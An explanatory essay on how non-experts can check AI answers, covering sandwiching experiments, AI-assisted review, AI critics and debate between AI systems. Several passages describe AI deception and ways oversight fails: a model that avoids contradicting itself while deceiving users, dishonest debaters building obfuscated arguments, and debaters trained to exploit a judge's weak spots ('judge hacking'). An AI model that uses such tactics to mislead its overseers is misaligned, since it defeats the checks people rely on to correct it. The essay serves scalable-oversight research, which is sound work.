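The European Union's AI Act relies on organisations being able to provide people who can check AI systems. Once its rules on high-risk systems take effect, Article 26 will require those who use such systems, for example to select job applicants or assess borrowers, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

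This goes further than the American exemption for medical software, which depends on whether a professional could review the basis for a recommendation. But the article sets no test of competence. If a bank appoints a loan officer who is more skilled than 98 per cent of people (θ = 2), and *a* is also 2, she would catch 88 per cent of errors of difficulty 1 but only 12 per cent of errors of difficulty 3. Whether she is competent depends on which errors the system makes, and the bank may not know that until something goes wrong. Her skill may also decline if the system does most of the work, as the colonoscopy study suggests.

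The duty falls on organisations and professionals. It does not help a person who asks a chatbot at home about her illness or lease, because the Act's definition of those who deploy AI excludes personal use.

### Fewer errors and easier checks

People are not necessarily worse off when they catch a smaller share of errors. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong and a reader catches half of those errors, so she accepts 10 wrong answers. A later version gets 2 of every 100 wrong, and she catches only one error in ten. She now accepts an average of 1.8 wrong answers per 100. For someone with everyday questions, the number of wrong answers accepted may matter more than the share of errors caught.

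A fall in missed errors from 10 to 1.8 is less reassuring when one missed error can do great damage, or when better answers lead people to ask about riskier things. A man who once asked a chatbot which painkiller to buy may now ask whether he needs to go to hospital. If a wrong answer to the second question does ten times as much harm, the 1.8 errors he misses now do more harm in total than the 10 he missed before.

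Some answers also stay easy to check however hard they were to find. The mathematician Leonhard Euler guessed in the eighteenth century that at least five fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find an exception:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

The guess had stood for almost two hundred years, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides equal 61,917,364,224. An error in this answer would have a very low *b*, even though the problem was difficult.

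Leech and colleagues count 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 per cent, as counterexamples, which disprove a claim by giving an exception. Many involve objects that only a specialist can recognise, so not all are as easy to check as a sum. The rest are mostly general proofs, for which readers have to follow the argument or trust a proof checker.

Some difficult proofs can be checked quickly. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, which he had obtained with the company's AI model Claude. According to 72news.ru, researchers verified it within about a week. But the Riemann hypothesis is among the most famous problems in mathematics, so a claimed proof gets the attention of the best people in the field. Most of the October manuscripts have received far less.

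AI can also help people check answers. An AI-assisted review found errors in FrontierMath that the people who wrote and reviewed the problems had missed, and a reader can ask a chatbot to explain a step until she understands it. In the model, help that added half a standard deviation to everyone's skill would increase the number of people able to catch an error of difficulty 4 about sevenfold, from 38,000 to about 280,000. The same help would increase the number at difficulty 0 by less than half. Help would make the largest proportional difference where capable checkers are scarcest, but only if it made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since an explanation that only made them more confident would not change the number.

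## Non-experts checking AI answers with an AI assistant

An AI assistant could help a reader catch errors she would miss alone, but it could also lead her to dismiss a justified doubt. Researchers working on *scalable oversight* look for ways people can reliably check AI systems more capable than themselves, and they try to make such help dependable even as the systems improve. Developers who train models on human ratings need dependable help as much as readers do.

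### How a sandwiching experiment works

A method for checking AI answers is hard to test when nobody can judge those answers. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed working with models that already do better than many people at some task. If experts still know more than the model, non-experts can try to reach the right answers with its help, and the experts can judge how close they came. Researchers call this *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts represent everyone in a future where no expert knows more than the model.

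To test whether people can check a chatbot's advice about surgery, researchers can have surgeons settle the correct answers to a set of questions, then withhold those answers from participants. People without medical training answer the same questions while talking to the chatbot. The surgeons must not help them, even by suggesting what to ask, because the experiment stands in for tasks beyond every surgeon, where nobody could give such help. Researchers can also create the knowledge gap themselves by letting participants read only a paper's summary while the model reads the whole paper.

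One early critic doubted that any general method would pass such tests. A business owner who hires a lawyer knows what she wants but can't judge the contract, and the critic expected her to get a worse one than an owner who knows the law, even though people have faced this problem for centuries. The comparison is discouraging, but unlike the business owner, a chatbot user can question her adviser for hours at almost no cost and ask the same question again in a new chat that doesn't include the first answer.

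Participants can score 75 per cent just by copying a model that is right on 75 per cent of the questions, so researchers compare them with the model alone as well as with unaided people. Let *A* be the share of questions the model gets right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that people replace with the right one, and *f* the share of its right answers that they reject. The assisted participants' accuracy is

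*A* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *A*) × *c*,

which is higher than the model's only if

*c* / *f* > *A* / (1 − *A*).

If a model is right 75 per cent of the time, checking its answers improves on copying them only when the catch rate is more than three times the false alarm rate. The catch rate has to be more than nine times as high if the model is right 90 per cent of the time, and more than 99 times as high at 99 per cent. The better the model, the better people have to be at telling its errors from its correct answers.

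### Questioning an unreliable chatbot

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They had people answer difficult questions while talking to a chatbot that often made mistakes. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others were about long passages and had a time limit.

The researchers encouraged participants to experiment, for example by asking the chatbot for relevant quotations and searching the passage to check that they were real, or by asking for the best arguments for and against each option. They also recommended restarting the conversation several times, because the chatbot rarely contradicted itself and, after making a mistake, often gave later replies that were consistent with it.

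People who talked to the chatbot did better than both unaided people and the chatbot alone. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the experiment as a first proof of concept for sandwiching. But the chatbot was much weaker than current ones, and whether people could do the same with a better one depends partly on how participants beat it.

### Answering what you know and copying the rest

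Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the others, which is a simpler explanation than skilled questioning. On the factual questions, participants were less likely to answer correctly when they had exchanged more than one round of messages with the chatbot, and a repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern.

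Suppose a woman knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model gets 65 per cent right whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers her 40 and copies the model on the other 60, she gets 40 + 39 = 79 right. She beats the model by 14 points without examining anything it told her, because she already knew the answers to 14 of the questions it got wrong. If she knows a share *k* of the answers, her advantage over the model is

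*k* × (1 − *A*).

If the model's accuracy rises to 95 per cent, her advantage shrinks to 2 points.

The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. People may have talked longer about questions they found hard, which would produce the same pattern even if talking helped. Recchia and colleagues also acknowledge that this explanation doesn't account for the gains on the long passages, where people and the chatbot may have had different strengths as readers.

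The paper's own experiment used questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. Each of 192 people answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers, and GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always. For each question, they made a guess, questioned GPT-3.5 and then answered again, taking a median of about seven minutes.

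Their accuracy rose from 55 per cent to 71 per cent, but the model alone scored 75 per cent. Every participant had one question that the model had got wrong, which makes 192 in all, and they answered 72 of these correctly. That is a catch rate of 37.5 per cent. To score 71 per cent overall, they must have rejected about 18 per cent of the model's right answers, so

d′ = z(0.375) − z(0.18) = −0.32 + 0.92 = 0.60.

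This is about the same as in Shaw and Nave's experiment with short arithmetic problems. The catch rate was only about twice the false alarm rate, and with this model it had to be more than three times as high for checking to be worthwhile.

Questioning caught about one error in five, fewer than the 37.5 per cent figure suggests. In 20 of the 72 conversations counted in that figure, the model argued for the right answer with the participant, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers tested it beforehand. In another 12, the participant pressed the wrong option by mistake, already knew the answer, broke the rules by asking an outside source or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from several of its replies.

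Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that gives the same wrong account every time. Newer models may contradict themselves less often, and a model that was competently deceiving its users would avoid contradictions.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Participants in that experiment were not supposed to look anything up. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 questions each on the same four subjects over several weeks. Participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes without using AI. GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to research.

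People with the list got 73 per cent right, and those without it got 74 per cent. A separate group of ten, who searched the web without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73 per cent. That group was too small for a firm comparison, since two of its members beat all 106 people in the main experiment and two scored below almost all of them. But its results don't suggest that reading GPT-4's answer helped people who had 20 minutes and a search engine.

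Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller in those cases. Offering some of them $15 for each correct answer didn't prevent this. The researchers suggest that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any surrounding claim.

One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" from two options that differed in a single word. One point on GPT-4's list was whether the opening words really mean "At the funeral, I". A participant who looked this up and found that they do might well trust GPT-4 more. But both options began with the same words, so to choose between them she needed to look up the word that differed.

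The list did include that word, in first and second place. But the specialists who reviewed the lists thought only half of the points GPT-4 marked as high priority were likely to help a non-expert. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had done better than showing people a leading model's own answer.

### Fewer errors caught at the same overall accuracy

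Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested two kinds of AI help on a much larger scale. They collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from 416 people recruited online. Some items were about whether a chatbot had deceived its user or whether a household robot should refuse a task, and others were about facts.

Three people answered each item unaided, three with one kind of help and three with the other. The researchers treated each group of three as a committee and took its most common answer. They compared the committees with two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

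Unaided committees were right on 62.5 per cent of the items and Sonnet on 65.3 per cent, but they often made different mistakes. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5 per cent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78 per cent of the time. On seven of the eight datasets, the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate than the committees overall.

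The 12.7 per cent does not estimate how often a group of non-experts could correct a chatbot in everyday use, because Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a model scored below 70 per cent in a trial run and left out others that models had nearly mastered. A person reading an answer alone also lacks the benefit of a vote among three.

In one kind of help, Sonnet suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason, and people saw them in random order without knowing which one Sonnet preferred. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. It then divided what was still unresolved again, or drafted a final answer for the person to review.

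In the table, a committee catches an error when it correctly answers an item the model got wrong. The false alarm rates and d′ are calculated from the published figures.

| Help | Compared with | Errors caught | False alarms | Right overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet | 36.7% | 24% | 62.5% | 0.4 |
| Suggested answers | Sonnet | 20.6% | 16% | 61.7% | 0.2 |
| None | Gemini | 36.2% | 22% | 62.5% | 0.4 |
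| Divided task | Gemini | 21.8% | 11% | 64.5% | 0.5 |

With suggested answers, the committees' catch rate fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent, but they also rejected fewer of Sonnet's right answers. These two changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy barely changed.

The values of d′ are rough, partly because a committee can reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one. By this measure, people with suggested answers seem to have become worse at telling Sonnet's errors from its correct answers. People with a divided task agreed with Gemini more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seem to have stayed about as good at telling the difference.

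In one of the conversations, Sonnet's suggestions seem to have misled people. A user asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders matched their demographic group, and it chose "statistically less likely", which presumes that the user is male. When the user then asked about their gender, the chatbot replied that it had no information about it. The dataset labels this second reply deceptive, and all three unaided people agreed, but two of the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions said it was not deceptive. One suggestion described the reply as truthful, and the other mentioned the contradiction only as a possible argument.

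More generally, when Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but the list also contained the right one, people picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time on the deception dataset and 16 per cent of the time on a dataset about which of two replies a user had preferred.

### Why the drop may not be an effect of the help

Shi and colleagues don't claim that the help caused the drop in corrections. They collected the judgements in separate online studies, and it isn't clear from their records whether they assigned people at random, so the people who got help may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. On the household-robot tasks, for example, only 11 people made all the unaided judgements, so a few unusually careful ones could have raised the unaided catch rate considerably.

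The researchers also don't know who used a search engine. On factual questions designed for web search, committees given suggested answers, which Sonnet wrote without searching, scored 26.3 points lower than unaided committees. If the unaided people looked the facts up and the others read the suggestions instead, the lower scores came as much from not searching as from the suggestions.

Small technical choices can also produce such differences. An early version of the analysis discarded about a quarter of the unaided answers on one dataset because people had typed them in different formats. When the researchers corrected this, most of the apparent advantage of dividing tasks on that dataset disappeared. Some of the reference answers are also debatable, such as the answer that a robot should refuse to slice a potato without guidance.

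Even so, people rejected fewer of the model's errors with both kinds of help. A randomized experiment would show how much of this drop is due to the help.

One way around the problem is to have people answer without help, then choose between their answer and the model's. Shi and colleagues tried this in 260 configurations, mostly by comparing human and model confidence. Even the best rule for each configuration averaged 0.3 points below always using the more accurate source. People could correct many of the model's errors, but the researchers found no reliable way to tell when to use the human answer.

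### Suggested answers and divided tasks

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), had similar results with suggested answers. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and concentrated on questions where the model was least confident. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about level with the model's own 37.7 per cent. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

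So suggested answers mostly help people reach answers the model already has. They can also save work, for example by narrowing a long text to one claim the reader can check. But Xu and colleagues found that people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Changing the order alone probably wouldn't prevent this, since people in the later experiment also missed correct alternatives in a shuffled list.

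Dividing a question helped when its parts could be answered separately. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 10 on facts that people could look up, though only a handful of questions came from each dataset. On conversations in which an AI might be acting deceptively, people who worked through divided tasks got none right. If the conversation was about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

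The tenant whose landlord had allowed a dog could have the same difficulty if a chatbot's steps don't include checking whether the lease can be changed only in writing.

### AI critics

A model can look for faults in an answer instead of suggesting one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to write comments on problems in AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' comments to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

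The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer false ones, so their main contribution in this experiment was to reject the critic's false reports. That required being able to read code, so non-experts may be unable to do it.

Developers and researchers have since used AI critics to look for errors in legal briefs, FrontierMath problems and the actions of medical AI agents. Mathematicians could judge whether the FrontierMath warnings were correct. But Ghafouri's results suggest that most medical warnings would be false where errors are rare, and a patient usually can't tell which ones to act on.

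A critic can still help a non-expert who can check its objection herself. The secretary of the tennis club can't assess a comment that her site "lacks proper authorisation", but she can follow a suggestion to try opening another member's page. After reading a comment that a reply about paracetamol leaves out the daily limit, the man with toothache can look for the limit in the leaflet, where he will also find out if the objection is false.

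### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant could also only find material and leave the judgement to the reader. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment by Rishub Jain, who led their project, and others. People relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's verdict. This agrees with the earlier experiment, in which retrieved passages helped people more than a language model's explanations.

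If an assistant shows evidence without giving a verdict, the reader has none to copy, but the assistant still chooses which evidence to show. An assistant that found India's 2022 judgment on house sales but not the order recalling it would mislead the reader with a real source. The reader also has to understand the evidence, which is easier with a visa rule than with a series of court decisions.

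### Arguments for both sides

In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read two short arguments written by GPT-4, one for each possible answer, before they questioned the model. These participants were more accurate than the others on questions the model had got wrong, and the researchers did not find them less accurate on questions it had got right. Overall, participants who read the arguments scored 73 per cent and the others scored 69 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group scored higher than the model, which got 75 per cent.

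The researchers had not planned the comparison on the model's errors in advance, so it needs repeating. But its result is consistent with the experiment on German criminal law, where arguments for and against also helped people recover from the AI system's mistakes.

It is less clear why arguments for both sides should help when a list of suggested answers, each with a reason, did not. This may be because the researchers who wanted two arguments told the model to defend each answer as well as it could. A model that lists its most likely answers may give much weaker reasons for the ones it doubts, as Sonnet did when it described the chatbot's contradiction as something one could argue. If so, people who chose from the list were comparing a strong argument with a weak one.

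However, participants who read the two arguments estimated less accurately than the other group how likely they were to be right. Recchia and colleagues explain this by the behaviour of the other group, who mostly trusted the model with high confidence and were usually right to. Reading both arguments may therefore protect against some errors but make readers hesitate more over correct answers, which matters little if the reader can look the point up but more if she has to decide at once.

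A non-expert reading two arguments about evidence law also has no independent way to tell which one relies on a false claim. In this experiment, neither argument included a rebuttal of the other, so an invented rule went unchallenged unless the reader questioned it.

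## Non-experts judging a debate between AI systems

In a *debate*, a second AI system looks for false claims in the first one's argument and tries to show the judge why they are false. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly.

### Narrowing a dispute

Two equally able systems receive the same question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave more true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Both may give the same answer, but in experiments researchers usually assign one of them a wrong answer to see whether the judge accepts it.

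Suppose the woman injured in Tennessee reads a debate about how long she has to sue. One system says six years and cites a statute. Its opponent says one year and points out that the statute comes from Maine. The first system replies that the time limit can start later for an injury nobody could have noticed at first. The opponent answers that an ambulance took her to hospital on the day of the accident. She doesn't know the law of either state, but she can see which state's name is on the statute, and she remembers the ambulance. Without the opponent, she would have had no reason to check which state's statute the first system had cited.

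The judge may have to check very little. Suppose a system claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below one million (the correct figure is 78,498). It has to state how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. If the two figures add up to 80,000, at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent picks a wrong one. The system then has to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

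Irving and colleagues generalise this example. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Without a debate, the same judge can settle only questions whose answers are quick to check once found.

Developers would hold the debates during training and reward the winner, hoping the system learns to give answers that would survive a challenge. Chatbot users would not have to read the debates.

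All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They present it as something to test. It could fail if one debater is much stronger and tells lies that its opponent cannot refute, so they suggest using two copies of the same system. It could also fail because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. For example, a patient who has always heard that fatty food is unhealthy may not accept the opposite advice for pancreatic cancer, however good the reasons.

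A judge may also have to rule on claims containing terms she doesn't understand. Someone who doesn't know what a forgetful functor or a left adjoint is can still see that if there is only one forgetful functor, and it has only one left adjoint, then there is only one left adjoint of a forgetful functor. Irving and colleagues hoped that debates about very long proofs would come down to steps like this, but they expected readers to feel uneasy about this idea.

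### Flaws that neither debater can find

The dispute about prime numbers works only because the opponent can identify which half is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found remedies for several simple tricks. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning suited it, so they designed a rule that lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier, which has no access to the debate since then.

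They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can locate the error. Their simplest example uses a 617-digit number that mathematicians know to be a product of smaller numbers, although nobody has found them. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no such factors, divides the possible factors into two ranges, and claims that neither range contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell would be able to find a factor by halving the range repeatedly. If the honest debater picks a range and the splitting continues, the debate will almost certainly end with a small range that contains no factor, and the judge will see that the dishonest debater's claim about that range is true.

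Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to recognise this particular trick, but for all the physics questions they studied, they could construct arguments that were much harder to tell from honest ones. The debater makes many relevant claims, each of which is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong, about five of every ten claims will be false, and neither debater will know which.

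The judge can't reject an argument just because it is long, since a true answer may need a long argument. If an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, and the judge is 99 per cent sure of each one, independently of the others, she should be 37 per cent sure of the conclusion (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37). An honest debater who has made no mistakes may therefore look no more convincing than a dishonest one.

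*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) changes the rules of debate so that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computing, whereas the original theory allowed it an exponential amount. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that people could check, which gives up much of the saving that made debate attractive.

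*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes which system has to find the flaw. One system, the *prover*, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then choose one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

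For the 617-digit number, the estimator could call each claim about a range 50 per cent likely. A dishonest prover would then have to say which estimate is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. It can't locate the factor either, so it can only guess, and on average it gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can always keep a dishonest prover from gaining an advantage in this way, with computing effort comparable to the prover's.

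An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not overturn the conclusion. A programmer's case that her code works is stable if it rests on many separate tests, so that a reader could doubt any one of them and still believe the code works. A case with 100 steps that must all hold is not stable. If a true answer has only unstable arguments for it, the judge will reject it. That mistake is safe, but nobody knows how many useful answers it would rule out.

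According to a July 2026 revision, the main theorem in an earlier version contained an error, which three of the paper's authors found and fixed. The corrected theorem still assumes that the human verdict on the last small claim is reliable, and that assumption has to be tested in experiments.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first experiment in which debate clearly helped human judges. The researchers had two debaters read a science-fiction story, then assigned one the right answer to a question about it and the other a wrong answer. The judge could not see the story, but the debaters could show her short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. She gave her answer when she had read enough. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took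 turns as debaters and judges.

The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. They picked that answer at random, so the expert defended a wrong one half of the time. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33 per cent, the judge had stopped too early. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues concluded that more skilled debaters should make debates more reliable and consultancies less reliable. When they used GPT-4 in place of human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy, perhaps because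 the model was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid a text from the judge but used language models as debaters. Debate helped people and weaker AI models judge correctly, and judges did even better when the debaters were optimised to be more persuasive.

Debate did better in both experiments because a genuine quotation from the story could settle a dispute, and neither debater could forge one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text. Some of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the debaters finding the right passage for the judge.

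### Ten little-known technologies

When people ask a chatbot a factual question, there is usually no hidden text for two debaters to quote. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments on this harder case with 507 non-experts. The experiments covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and the 3D printing of organs. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement.

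Participants said which of two statements they believed and how confident they were. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words, and answered again. Other participants questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, which could be the false one. The researchers told everyone not to look anything up.

One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The debater with the true statement explained that the United States had banned such flights over its territory, which kept Concorde off profitable routes. Its opponent said the government had only paid for research and given up, adding, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The debate had narrowed the dispute to a point that anyone could look up in a minute. A judge who remembered Concorde could settle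 it at once, but one who had never heard of it had to choose between two confident accounts. The results may therefore understate how much debate can help people who are free to search.

In the table, the numbers of people who changed their minds are calculated from the published percentages.

| What people read | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
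|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 18 | 11 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

After the debate, 19 of the 54 people who had started with the wrong answer (35 per cent) switched to the right one, and 4 of the 38 who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. People changed their minds even more often after a consultancy, in which they heard from a single persuasive adviser, but they switched to the wrong answer about as often as to the right one. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, more than after a debate (58 to 68). The consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate, and someone reading one chatbot's answer at home is in a similar position.

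The gain after debate, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, is unlikely to be due to chance, but the final score is still low. Someone tossing a coin for each of 92 questions would do at least as well about one time in eleven. The debate group also started below the level of guessing, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. After reading, it scored nine points higher than that group, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size in samples this small.

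The averages also depend on whom the researchers included. They wanted about half of the participants to start with a mistaken view of the general topic, for instance that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft, and they removed responses at random when needed to keep that balance. After the debate, 70 per cent of those who had started with the right view chose the true statement, compared with 44 per cent of those who had started with the wrong one. If four in five readers had started with the right view, and the debates had affected each group in the same way, about 65 per cent would have ended up right. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how a debate changes people's views than of how often a typical reader would be right after one.

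Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carries over to other questions. For example, someone who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Participants given such related questions scored 58.4 per cent, almost the same as those who answered the question they had read about, and the researchers took this as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the rise from 50.6 per cent was not statistically significant, and the score was not reliably better than guessing. The comparison between the two groups was also too imprecise to rule out a difference of 13 points or more in either direction.

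Readers who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Among people who had read a debate on the question they were answering, including those who went on to discuss it in groups, 61 per cent were right. Among the 28 per cent who were at least 85 per cent confident, three quarters were right. A developer could use only the confident verdicts and send the other questions to specialists, though one in four of those verdicts would still be wrong.

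### Panels of human and AI judges

Carro and colleagues got the highest human score by combining individual verdicts. They grouped people's answers afterwards into 72 panels of three who had read the same debate, so the members of a panel never met. When the votes of more confident members counted for more, the panels' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. With a simple majority vote, it rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent.

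Voting improved accuracy by about as much as the jury theorem predicts. About 59 per cent of the people in the pool from which the researchers drew the panels were right after their debate, and three independent voters with that accuracy would reach a correct majority about 63 per cent of the time. Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent in groups of two to four people who talked about the debate in a chat room for up to ten minutes.

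The researchers also ran panels of AI judges and wrote a true or false general belief into each judge's instructions. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges with the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8 per cent of the time, while outnumbered judges with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7 per cent of the time. One would expect the opposite if truth were easier to defend than falsehood. In panels that mixed different models and personas, outnumbered judges with the right answer were less likely to change their answer than those with the wrong one. The contrast between mixed and uniform panels was clear in panels of seven. These results come from AI judges, so they can't show that outnumbered people would give way in the same manner.

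### When a debate helps an AI judge

People are too slow and expensive to judge every debate in training, so Irving and colleagues suggested training AI judges to predict human verdicts.

Carro and colleagues found that debates did not consistently help AI judges. When the judges were given no added beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. These models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from the debates.

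Elasky and colleagues investigated what makes the difference. In their experiments, one model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Debate beat consultancy in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy, and they rejected about as many right ones.

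Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two combinations without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did far less checking once a critic had spoken, summarising its opinion as testimony instead. The researchers acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. They also found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, because a single critique supplied most of the benefit. Reading one critique would be much less work for a reader at home than following a whole debate.

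### Learning a judge's weak spots

Training a system to win debates, like training it on human ratings, rewards it for finding the mistakes its judge tends to make. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image-recognition program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. But the dishonest debater found digits that the judge could be led to confuse, and its successful lies were concentrated on those few. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The judge's errors with random pixels were more scattered.

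Researchers now call it *judge hacking* when debaters exploit the judge. In recent work summarised by Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI model as judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training with debate reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards, compared with ordinary training on an AI model's ratings. Debate may therefore lessen the problem without removing it.

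A dishonest debater would benefit most from mistakes that most human judges make, such as believing that any reassuring explanation of a headache is probably right. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the danger. In Carro's experiments, 507 people judged debaters that had not been trained to persuade them. The researchers also assigned the debaters their statements, so the debaters could not pick the false claims that people find easiest to believe.
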